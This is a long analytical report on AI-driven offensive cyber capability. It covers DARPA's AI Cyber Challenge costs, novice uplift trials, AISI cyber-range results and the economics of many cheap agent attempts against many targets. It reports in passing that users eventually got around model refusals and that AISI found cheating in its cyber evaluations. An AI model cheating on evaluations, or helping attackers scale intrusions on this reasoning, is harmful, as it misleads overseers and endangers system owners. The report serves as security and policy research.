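The second row comes from the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report for each team. It is so far below 2,360 that DARPA's figure must include duplicates, and one team may account for most of them. Lacrosse's system crashed and never recovered, and it submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single planted flaw. If DARPA counted all of those, they make up about half of the successes in the final. Lacrosse spent about $7,800, so by this measure the last-place team would look cheap, at under $7 per success.

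The last row is misleading in the other direction, because it divides the total cost by the real flaws alone, even though the systems spent much of their time on planted ones. Zhang and colleagues also count 25 real flaws instead of DARPA's 18, perhaps because DARPA published its figure within days of the final. With 25, the cost falls to about $14,000 per real flaw and $4,500 per flaw of either kind.

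The figures in the thousands are a much better comparison with bug bounties than $152, because a company normally pays a bounty once for each new flaw, however many people report it. Even those figures include planted flaws that nobody would pay for.

Running only one of these systems would have cost less per flaw. Trail of Bits (2025) reports finding 28 vulnerabilities for $39,600, or about $1,400 each. Team Atlanta made 43 correct proofs for $103,300, or about $2,400 each. The overall figure is higher because seven teams searched the same code and often found the same flaws. Together they submitted about 200 correct proofs, not counting duplicates within a team.

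These figures exclude the cost of building the systems. The finalists' $2 million grants alone totaled $14 million, 39 times the cost of running the final. Later users avoid most of the building cost, though, because DARPA required all the finalists to make their systems open source.

### Which techniques earned the results?

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the planted flaws to see how hard they were to find, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per fuzz target, with three runs in total. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but 4 of the 23 in Java programs, which often accept only inputs that follow complicated rules.

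The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed. If DARPA's total of 54 is right, plain fuzzing could have found the other 32, about three-fifths of the total, without AI.

That comparison somewhat favours the fuzzers, because the researchers ran them only on fuzz targets that could reach a planted flaw, while the contest systems had to work out where to look. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the flaws easy to find, because they wanted to test patching. On the other hand, a longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more.

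Of the 22 flaws that needed something better, 15 were in challenges where the system had to examine a particular change to the code. Language models could read the change, identify the flaw and write an input to trigger it, even when that input had to meet conditions that randomly altered inputs almost never meet. Two teams had added an older technique that steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, but neither found any flaw in these challenges that the other teams had missed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language models account for most of this success. They didn't test this by removing the models from a system and running it again, but it is the most plausible explanation.

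Machine time still achieved a lot with little use of language models. The team 42-b3yond-6ug built its system around conventional fuzzing and spent $38,700 on computing but only $1,100 on language models. It earned 70 points for proving flaws, second only to Team Atlanta's 80, and its 41 correct proofs cost about $970 each. It came sixth overall, largely because it lost most of its points for patches to a software error in its submission system.

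To test patching, the researchers gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, the proof and crash report for each of the 63 flaws. For 53 of them, it produced a patch that passed every automatic check: the program compiled, the proof no longer worked and the functional tests passed. Two experts read those patches and accepted only 33. Many of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the flaw, or changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover. Even the more accurate contest systems got roughly one patch in five or six wrong.

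On this evidence, repeated attempts help more with finding flaws than with fixing them, because no check confirms a patch as reliably as a crash confirms a flaw. A defender who generates a thousand patches still needs someone to read them.

### Running many attempts at once is hard

The gap between the teams arose mainly because most of their systems broke down. Zhang and colleagues think Trail of Bits and Theori, which came second and third, probably ran into trouble on Wireshark, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Both scored early and then hardly at all. Team Atlanta's system failed on one Java project but otherwise kept working, and it built most of its lead in the later phases, after its closest rivals had faltered.

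Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. But running reliably took considerable engineering skill. The systems had to keep dozens of searches going for six days on software that builds and fails in different ways, and several teams of specialists with $2 million each couldn't manage it. An attacker who tried to replace skill with more attempts would run into the same problems.

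Teams that spent more on language models generally scored higher, but we can't infer from this how much a larger budget helps, because there were only seven teams, their designs differed, and breakdowns distorted the scores. No team used its full budget, so a lack of money did not limit their scores.

### Real software after the contest

The real flaws are better evidence than the planted ones because nobody had put them there for the systems to find. Every team found at least one real flaw. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 25 real flaws were spread over 10 projects, and the systems patched 12 of these flaws.

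They say less about how the systems have performed since. The main obstacle they describe is that teams built the systems for large cloud installations and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while most open-source maintainers need something cheap that runs on one machine. Trail of Bits says a version of its system can run on a laptop, and DARPA and its partner agency offered the teams $1.4 million to help put their systems to use on critical infrastructure.

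Better models may have made much of this engineering unnecessary. The teams used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after the final, found its 500 vulnerabilities with only ordinary analysis tools. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but think fuzzers and other conventional tools will still help catch the models' mistakes.

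### From a proof to an attack

DARPA designed the second contest to reward defenders. Proofs that a flaw exists earned only about 29% of the points in the final, and most of the rest came from patches and bundles, which are no use to an attacker. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which system would be most dangerous if an attacker used it.

The organisers also did some of the attacker's work by supplying 301 ready-made fuzz targets, which covered every scored challenge. They excluded five challenges that had none from the scoring. For most software outside projects like OSS-Fuzz, someone would have to write these targets first. DARPA has since released a tool that generates them automatically, which should lower this barrier for both attackers and defenders.

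The two contests also required different kinds of proof. At DEF CON in 2016, Mayhem had to demonstrate control of a program, though only on a simplified system. The AI Cyber Challenge used real software, but making it crash was generally enough. One of PPP's players, who had also worked on the Cyber Grand Challenge, told Vamosi that getting from a crash to a working exploit was the messier part, and the part where people mattered most. Models have improved greatly at it since then, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ExploitBench show. But the AI Cyber Challenge didn't require a working exploit, so the $5,000 per flaw does not include the cost of writing one.

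## Can automation make up for a lack of human expertise?

Specialists built every system in the DARPA contests, but an attacker who hopes to replace skill with speed may not have any. We therefore also need to know how much automated tools help people with little experience. In a 2019 experiment, a group of mostly relative beginners found about eleven times as many bugs when they could pick easy targets from a long list as when they had to work on two hard ones. Trials of AI chatbots in 2025 found smaller and much less certain gains. By spring 2026, agents could do some of the same tasks with almost no human involvement.

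### The Cyber Command experiment

In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues wanted to test what they saw as hackers' bad habit of choosing one piece of software and working hard on it with no sign that it will pay off. They recruited twelve people from US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to look for bugs in OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers. The twelve came from fifteen applicants, eight of whom had less than a year of hacking experience. The first day included a class on AFL, one of the fuzzers that Böhme and Falk tested.

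The researchers then formed two balanced teams of six. A team working in depth spent four days on two programs, both of which OpenWrt runs by default and exposes to the network. A team working in breadth could choose from about 1,000 other packages, and its leader encouraged people to give up on anything they couldn't manage in about two hours. Under both strategies, people mainly wrote harnesses, also called fuzz targets, and left the searching to the machine. After four days the teams swapped strategies.

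Because fuzzing is random, the researchers ran each harness three separate times, for 24 hours on two processor cores, and counted the distinct bugs.

| Team and strategy | Harnesses | Bugs found in each of the three trials |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth (first week) | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, breadth (second week) | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, breadth (first week) | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, depth (second week) | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

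Practice doesn't explain the difference, because Team B did far worse in its second week than in its first. Improved skill doesn't explain it either. The researchers tested everyone's skill three times, giving them an hour with five unfamiliar programs, and found no significant improvement. The p-value of 0.02024 narrowly missed the strict cut-off of 0.020, so the participants may well have learned something, but a small gain in skill can't account for an elevenfold gap between two weeks' work by the same people. The uplift was in throughput, which a test of individual skill would have largely failed to detect.

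### Was it the strategy or the targets?

Nosco and colleagues raise and accept the objection that the breadth teams had far more software to search and that most of it was easier. They reply that real systems have the same imbalance. A router contains a few well-studied programs and many neglected ones, and an attacker can start with the neglected ones.

The two teams wrote 103 breadth harnesses and 20 depth harnesses. Every harness got the same machine time, so the breadth harnesses ran for about five times as long in total. They also found more bugs each, about 0.73 on average against 0.33. So having more harnesses accounts for roughly a factor of five in the gain, and finding more bugs per harness for roughly another factor of two. Easy targets probably contributed to both, because a simple program takes less time to prepare for fuzzing, and because ten harnesses aimed at the same program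 will often find the same bugs.

The reply holds for an attacker who can use a bug in any package, but many attackers can't. The two programs in the depth condition were running and reachable on every default installation, whereas many of the thousand packages were optional extras. One serious flaw in a default service could be worth more than dozens in software that few people install. The researchers' own formula for choosing targets allows for this:

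$$\text{profit} = (\text{likelihood} \times \text{value}) - (\text{time} \times \text{skill})$$

Their experiment gives good evidence about likelihood and time, but it did not measure the bugs' value. They report that the breadth teams' bugs were more varied and more relevant to security. Both breadth sessions, but neither depth session, found flaws that let a program write to memory it shouldn't. However, participants were not asked to turn any of these flaws into a working attack, and the count relied on software that groups similar crashes, so some bugs counted as distinct may be duplicates.

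The statistics are also weaker than they look. With both teams combined, the result easily passes the cut-off (p = 0.002), but each team's result alone narrowly fails. The p-values for the separate teams can be reproduced from the trial counts in the table, so the data points are repeated runs of the fuzzers, not people. The test therefore shows that running the same harnesses again would almost certainly give the same ordering, but not that another twelve people would produce similar harnesses. The two team leaders were also investigators on a study that favoured breadth from the start, though they say they tried not to let this affect how they led.

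Even so, an elevenfold difference that appears in both teams is hard to dismiss, and the participants' accounts are consistent with it. All twelve said a novice could contribute more easily to breadth. In the depth weeks, the less experienced members found useful information online early and then contributed much less, because the remaining work was too difficult for them.

However, breadth doesn't remove the need for experts. Under the researchers' system, beginners pass any target they can't handle, along with their notes, to someone more skilled. Breadth also creates new work. One program produced thousands of crashes, and the researchers were still looking for a way to sort through such results with limited staff.

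### Novices with chatbots

In the Cyber Command work, writing harnesses was the part that needed people, and by 2024 Google was using language models to do it. RAND's trial, which AISI commissioned, tested a more ambitious use of AI by having it help people carry out an attack from beginning to end. Aguirre and colleagues gave the AI group access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

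Almost nobody completed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. When AI did help novices, it helped most on the first questions of a chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people enough basic knowledge or motivation to keep going, rather than simply making them better at every step.

With about 78 people on each side, the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference in completion rates of less than about 20 percentage points, and novices were only part of that sample. The 18-point gain for novices on the easiest chain could therefore be real and still not reach statistical significance.

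The speed gains of 2.2 times for novices and 1.4 times for technical participants cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they probably lowered the AI group's average speed, and the gain for any given novice could be larger than 2.2 times.

The models' safeguards also slowed the participants down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. A refusal that an attacker eventually gets around doesn't change their success score, but it reduces the number of attacks they can attempt in a day.

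People can also be slow at getting help from AI even when it doesn't refuse. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour hacking contest. As the contest went on, many teams moved from working with the assistant to handing it whole tasks. The less experienced players wrote vague requests, and some fell into "answer shopping", asking repeatedly in the hope of a better reply. This doesn't work well, because a person who can't tell what is missing from a request is likely to leave it out again. Other beginners used the assistant to learn what they needed and solved challenges they couldn't otherwise have approached. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant helped overall.

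### Agents without the novice

Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 challenges, which were too new to be in the models' training data. They tested four agent designs, each with three Claude models. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32. The more advanced agents beat most of the teams in about a fifth of the running time. But with weaker models, all four designs did similarly badly. Automation got more out of a capable model by removing a person's poor instructions, but it couldn't supply an ability the model lacked.

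RAND's follow-up supports the same conclusion. An agent solved each challenge from the human trial in under an hour, while the trial's participants had eight hours and a chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. They gave it instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and otherwise intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

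RAND concludes that attacks that were out of reach for non-experts in 2025 are now available to anyone who can install Claude Code. Non-experts used to need a skilled programmer to write the malicious code, even when the vulnerability was already known, but an agent can now write and run it on demand. RAND thinks it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon.

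That conclusion is well supported for self-contained challenges like these, but it is still an inference, because RAND's researchers operated the agent and no novices took part in the second study. We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from using an agent and how much from the newer models, since both changed at once. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made on the same system. RAND treats this as a danger in itself, since an agent could build on an earlier intruder's work in the same way, but it also means that at least one of the agents' results was easier to achieve than it appears.

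It is less certain that results on these challenges extend to unpatched systems in general, partly because the challenges had no active defenders. RAND expected in June that simulated networks without defenders would also soon become too easy for AI, and the two Astra models' success on Zero Energy has since confirmed this.

Choosing what to attack may be harder to automate. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* describes a study in which two Israeli security companies tested agents in ten scenarios. The agents carried out attacks quickly and for a few dollars when a person gave them a clear target, but performed much worse when they had to choose targets and set priorities themselves. If a person has to select and describe every target, that person's time limits the number of attacks, however cheap each one is. But the Cyber Command participants did well enough by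 mostly working down an unsorted list of packages, so an attacker who will accept any victim may not need much judgement about targets.

### Did the trials measure speed?

A trial that records only whether attempts succeed can't detect throughput uplift. Most of the recent studies recorded time in some form, but they used it in ways that make their results hard to compare.

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out what two programs did without seeing their source code. Each person had help from AI models such as GPT-4o on one program, chosen at random, and none on the other. The researchers graded each person's understanding of each program from 0 to 8 and divided the grade by the minutes spent. With AI, the novices' rate rose by about 98%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The experts did not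 improve significantly, and the AI sometimes misled them about vulnerabilities.

That is a large gain for the novices, but it is hard to interpret because the measure divides the grade by the time. A novice's rate doubles if they understand twice as much in an hour, which is closer to capability uplift, or if they understand the same amount in half an hour, which is throughput uplift. With only 24 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference between novices and experts also doesn't prove that they performed equally well.

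The clearest example of speed improving far more than success comes from defence. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent on Microsoft's behalf with 167 security analysts, who had to pick out the malicious messages among emails that employees had reported as suspicious. At the accuracy the agent achieved on the test emails, analysts using it found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, while the share they caught rose only from 79% to 88%. If the agent was assumed to be 80% accurate, they still found about five times as many per minute, but the share they caught did not change significantly, so a trial that measured only that share would have missed the gain in speed.

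The 6.5 figure is partly calculated. Analysts in the trial read every email, and those with the agent's help were only 11% faster per email, which was not statistically significant. Bono then calculated the gain if they had read only the emails that the agent flagged. Since about 12% of the emails were malicious, skipping the rest would have spared them most of the reading, and this accounts for 83% of the gain. The breadth teams gained in a similar way by skipping hard software.

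The largest and least controlled comparison is Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, which covers a three-day contest in November 2025 with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. The company, which sells security training, reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the advantage falls to 70%, so much of the gap came from human-only teams that solved nothing, some of which may barely have tried. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the AI teams may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with.

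In the contest, AI also helped elite teams more than less-skilled ones. The speed advantage was 4.1 times for elite teams but 1.4 times across all teams, and *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. These teams probably did worse because they had to set up and direct their own agents, whereas the novices in the study by Basque and colleagues only had to click on a menu. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams were faster in Hack The Box's benchmarks but that the top human team solved more challenges.

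| Study | Sample | Comparison without AI | How it measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people | Separate control group | Time taken, among people who finished |
| Basque and colleagues | 48 people | Same people on another task | Understanding per minute |
| Bono | 167 people | Separate control group | Malicious emails found per minute, partly calculated |
| Hack The Box | 1,078 teams | Teams that did not use AI | Relative speed of the two kinds of team |
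| Tang and colleagues | 41 people, plus 12 agent combinations | None for the people | Running time of agents and teams |

All five studies had a fixed set of tasks, from two programs to 36 challenges. Participants who finish early have nothing more to do, so even careful timing only indirectly shows how much they could have done in a week. The Cyber Command experiment avoided this problem by giving the breadth teams a thousand targets, far more than they could finish, and counting what they produced. No recent trial of AI in attacks has done this while comparing a group using AI with a group working without it.

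## How much does a larger budget raise an agent's success?

A larger budget lets an agent run longer on each attempt or make more attempts. Longer attempts help recent models on cyber tasks, but each equal gain requires doubling the budget. More attempts help a lot when the agent fails by bad luck, and very little when it fails for the same reason every time. The budget that produces the best score also tends to be much larger than the one that produces the most successes per unit of spending, which matters for an attacker with many targets.

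### The AISI and Irregular study

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to allow long attempts, because many models got stuck early and a larger budget mostly added expense. AISI and the testing company Irregular checked whether this was still true and published the results in March 2026 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

Each organisation ran some of its private tasks on models released before November 2025 and models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the cap it uses for its time horizons. Irregular counted turns (single steps by the agent) instead of tokens and allowed 1,000.

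The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Older models also benefited, but less. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as too hard.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. (Böhme and Falk found a similar curve for fuzzers.) As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings. If the pattern held, reaching 55% would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI worries that a model could look safely below a capability threshold in a test with a small token budget and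 cross it when somebody uses a larger one.

Most attackers can easily afford to run an agent with a large budget. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts averaged under $1 on easier challenges and about $20 on most hard ones, with a few averages approaching $100. The costs add up for evaluators, who have to repeat the attempts over many tasks and models.

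AISI acknowledges that the study covered only cyber tasks and had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. AISI also could not separate the models' contribution to the gain from that of the software that runs them as agents, though models using the same kind of software differed in how well they used a large budget. The study is therefore good evidence that success keeps rising with budget, but weaker evidence of how steeply it rises.

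AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up published a few months later, found that the latest models scored still higher with budgets above 100 million tokens. Scores also rose with budget in software engineering and mathematics, but on a set of medical questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, which would make large budgets unusually useful for hacking, since an agent can run an exploit to see if it works.

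McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They warn that a low score at a single tight budget may reflect the test setup more than the model's ability. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, accepts reporting a score alone when extra spending hardly changes it, but otherwise wants the metric to account for spending.

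### Time horizons depend on the budget

AISI calculates a model's time horizon by running the model on tasks that take a human expert different amounts of time and fitting a curve to its success rate, which generally falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. Comparing the best models released over time gives a doubling time, the number of months the longest horizon takes to double.

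In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI had only six tasks that it expected to take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, within 2.5 million tokens, so the tasks were too short to show where such a model starts to fail.

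The fixed token cap lowers the measured horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens any agent had needed, for 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Tasks that took humans twice as long needed 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. An agent's failure on a long task may therefore only mean that it ran out of tokens.

Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. It also cut the horizon's doubling time over the past year to about five-eighths of what it was under the lower cap. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so a low cap understates both current capability and the pace of progress.

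The increase of several times is more credible than the exact figure of 14 hours. In May the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, and AISI could not calculate a horizon at all without the cap. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation.

### Results on the cyber ranges

AISI gives agents much larger token budgets on its cyber ranges. No model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, the model averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

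| Range | Model | Complete solves | Budget or cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
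| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | median solve $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | median solve $168 |

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but it went unsolved for longer than The Last Ones, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

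Ten attempts is also a very small sample. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports an earlier GPT-5.5 result of 2 of 10 on The Last Ones. The difference between 2 and 3, or even between 3 and 6, could easily be chance. The Zero Energy results are much stronger evidence. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 77%, it would solve the range twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time.

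Constantin reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last a lot longer. At the median prices in the table, $10,000 buys about 60 solves from GPT-6.2 Astra and 23 from GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solve took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

### One long attempt or many short ones

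An attacker with 100 million tokens could use them all on one attempt or make forty attempts of 2.5 million each. On The Last Ones, all forty would almost certainly fail, because each would run out of tokens long before the end. If the task is short but the agent often takes a wrong approach, forty attempts are much better than one.

If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the fuzzing formula applies here too. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. An agent with a 50% chance per attempt would succeed within four attempts 94% of the time.

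Real agents can fall far short of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code.

| Model | First attempt | Within four attempts, if the formula held | Within four attempts, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | over 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 96.2% | 68.7% |

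Three more attempts recovered about 93% of the tasks that Astra failed at first, but only about 29% of those that Sol failed.

Suppose two agents each solve 50 of 100 tasks on the first attempt. One has a 50% chance on every task each time it tries, so it solves about 94 within four attempts. The other can only ever solve the same 50, so more attempts don't raise its score. Sol's scores are much closer to the second agent's. If an agent fails because it lacks some knowledge, or because it misreads a certain kind of program the same way each time, it will mostly fail again when rerun.

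AISI saw something similar on Cooling Tower. It reported that the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure revealed little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment. A later version of the model got past the obstacle.

On SRE-Bench, four attempts by Sol solved fewer tasks than one attempt by Astra, so repetition didn't make up for weaker skill. But the benchmark fixes the list of tasks, whereas an attacker who will accept any victim can choose the tasks that Sol solves and ignore the others.

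How evaluators score repeated attempts can also change how capable an agent appears. Irregular reports that Astra averaged a 59% success rate across ten long attack scenarios but succeeded at least once on nine of them. The average is the better guide to what one attempt will achieve, while the nine successes better indicate what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly.

### Cost per success

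AISI and Irregular recommend calculating cost per success at several budgets, because it usually falls at first and then rises as the budget grows. This figure includes the cost of failed attempts.

With a very small budget, nearly every attempt ends before the agent can finish, so almost all the money is wasted. A larger budget lets more attempts finish, and the cost per success drops. Eventually, in most of the attempts still running, the agent has made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve. Further spending only prolongs these attempts, so the cost per success rises again. Both organisations found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

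The logarithmic pattern produces the same shape. Let *B* be the budget, *B*<sub>0</sub> the smallest budget at which the agent ever succeeds, and *k* a number that sets how quickly success rises. If every attempt uses its whole budget:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{B}{k \ln(B/B_0)}$$

The average number of tokens spent per success is lowest when *B* is about 2.7 times *B*<sub>0</sub>, whatever the value of *k*. In AISI's illustration, *B*<sub>0</sub> is about 1 million tokens, so this minimum would come at a budget of about 3 million, where the agent fails 92% of the time.

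With a budget of 2 million tokens per attempt and a 5% success rate, each success takes an average of 40 million tokens. With a budget of 50 million and a 30% success rate, each takes 167 million. The real gap would be somewhat smaller because successful attempts stop early. An attacker with 50 million tokens could expect 0.3 successes from one long attempt, or 1.25 from short attempts at 25 comparable targets.

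An evaluator who wants to know the hardest task a model can do should therefore use the large budget, but an attacker who wants to break many targets may do better with a small one. The calculation doesn't apply to 25 attempts at a single target, because the 5% could be a few easy targets that the agent always breaks. Repeated attempts at a hard target would then all fail.

The best model doesn't always produce the cheapest success. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the security firm XBOW found that giving an agent based on GPT-5.5 more time often produced results as good as Mythos Preview's for less money. But a better model can reduce the cost by wasting fewer tokens. Irregular calculated that if Astra and Sol cost the same per token, Astra's successful runs would still be substantially cheaper.

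### Attack and defence at the same cost

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) compared agents on attack and defence under equal spending limits. The attack tasks were 39 CTFs from the Cybench benchmark. The defence tasks were 31 questions from a public contest in which players search a fictional company's records to investigate two break-ins. Agents attempted each task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

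The researchers then worked out what each agent would have scored if they had stopped every attempt at $0.80.

| Model | Attack: score at $0.80, then at full budget | Defence: score at $0.80, then at full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6%, 74.4% | 91.3%, 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1%, 86.3% | 73.0%, 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5%, 94.0% | 74.1%, 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that a larger budget improves agents' results more reliably in attack than in defence. They also doubled DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit on the defence questions to $4.20, but its score rose by only 0.9 points, which could be chance.

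The contrast between attack and defence is less clear than it appears. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack, partly because it had so little left to gain on attack. The defence questions are also old and public, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still earned about half the points when given only the questions, with no records to search. Recalling an answer uses almost none of the budget, so memory would make defence scores rise less with a larger budget, whether or not real investigations benefit from one.

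Many cheap tool calls made up for much of the difference in quality between models on the attack tasks, but they didn't do so on defence. On the attack tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 145 calls per attempt and solved 86% of the challenges, while GPT-5.5 averaged 21 and solved 94%. Flash kept finding new solutions after more than 800 calls. On defence, Flash made 4,450 calls in total and earned 73% of the points, while Opus 4.8 made 603 and earned 94%.

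Flash's costs also fit the rising part of the curve. Kassianik and colleagues put its cost per solved challenge at $1.03 with the $0.80 limit and $1.45 with the $2.10 limit. Each additional success under the higher limit cost about four and a half times the average cost per success under the lower limit.

These costs per success are probably about three times too high, because the spending appears to cover all three attempts at each challenge, while the number solved is an average over the three. Opus 4.8's total of $94.58, for example, is more than 39 attempts could cost at $2.10 each. If every successful attempt is counted, Flash's costs per success fall to about $0.34 and $0.48. The comparison between the two limits stays the same.

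GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge in the comparison, $0.42, but it refused 106 of 117 attempts. Refusals cost almost nothing, so they added little to that figure. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, Sol's success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, though the researchers caution that other things may have changed between the two runs. Even so, a low cost per success is hard to interpret without knowing the success rate and the kind of access the user had.

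### What the costs leave out

Most of these figures cover only what the model's owner charges for using it. Kassianik and colleagues explicitly exclude servers, storage and the time analysts spend reviewing results. The figures for The Last Ones also leave out the cost of getting into the network, because the agent starts inside it.

Building and maintaining the system that runs the agents also costs money, and in DARPA's second contest it cost far more than running the final. An attacker who makes thousands of attempts can divide this cost among them, so it adds little to each.

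The work of checking results is harder to spread over many attempts, because it grows with the number of claimed successes. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an evaluator can't just count the tasks an agent appears to have solved. An attacker has less reason to care how an agent got in, but still has to find out whether it did and whether the access is worth anything.

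People may also have to choose targets, restart agents that have stopped and use what the agents obtain. At the prices in the Cybench comparison, even a little of this work costs more than the model. If a person paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each success, that adds $10 to a model bill of about $0.50. At ten minutes each, that person could handle at most 48 successes in an eight-hour day, however cheap the tokens become.

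## When can many attempts replace skill, and when can they not?

Many attempts can replace skill if the agent is good enough to make some progress, software can check whether it has succeeded, and a failed attempt wastes only tokens. Finding flaws and writing exploits often meet all three conditions. Breaking into a live network usually doesn't, because one mistake may alert the defenders and end the attack. Some targets are also so hard that a weak agent would fail no matter how often it tried.

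### Heelan's argument

Security researcher Sean Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, predicted that the number of tokens a group can use over time will soon replace its hackers as the limit on its ability to write exploits, break into networks and stay there. Heelan calls this "industrialisation" and sets two conditions for it.

Many attempts can replace skill only if two conditions hold. First, the agent must be able to search for a solution without human help. This requires suitable tools, somewhere to try things out, and enough basic ability to learn from each result, so that further spending goes toward new approaches. Second, there must be a fast, accurate and fully automatic verifier. Exploit writing suits both conditions because the verifier only has to check whether the exploit had its intended effect.

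Heelan tested the idea on a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to exploit it in six scenarios with different goals and protections. They wrote over 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most scenarios took less than an hour, and an Opus 4.5 run that used its full 30 million tokens cost about $30.

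The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, or about $50. But Heelan ran four agents at once and estimates that the true cost was closer to $150. That is the better estimate of cost per success because it includes the other runs.

As the scenarios got harder, Heelan could keep finding solutions by spending more, until he was limited by his budget rather than the models' ability. That fits AISI's finding that success keeps rising with budget. But the experiment involved one flaw in one program, which is far less complex than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and has about a tenth as much code. An expert also built the agents and verifiers, although that work needs doing only once.

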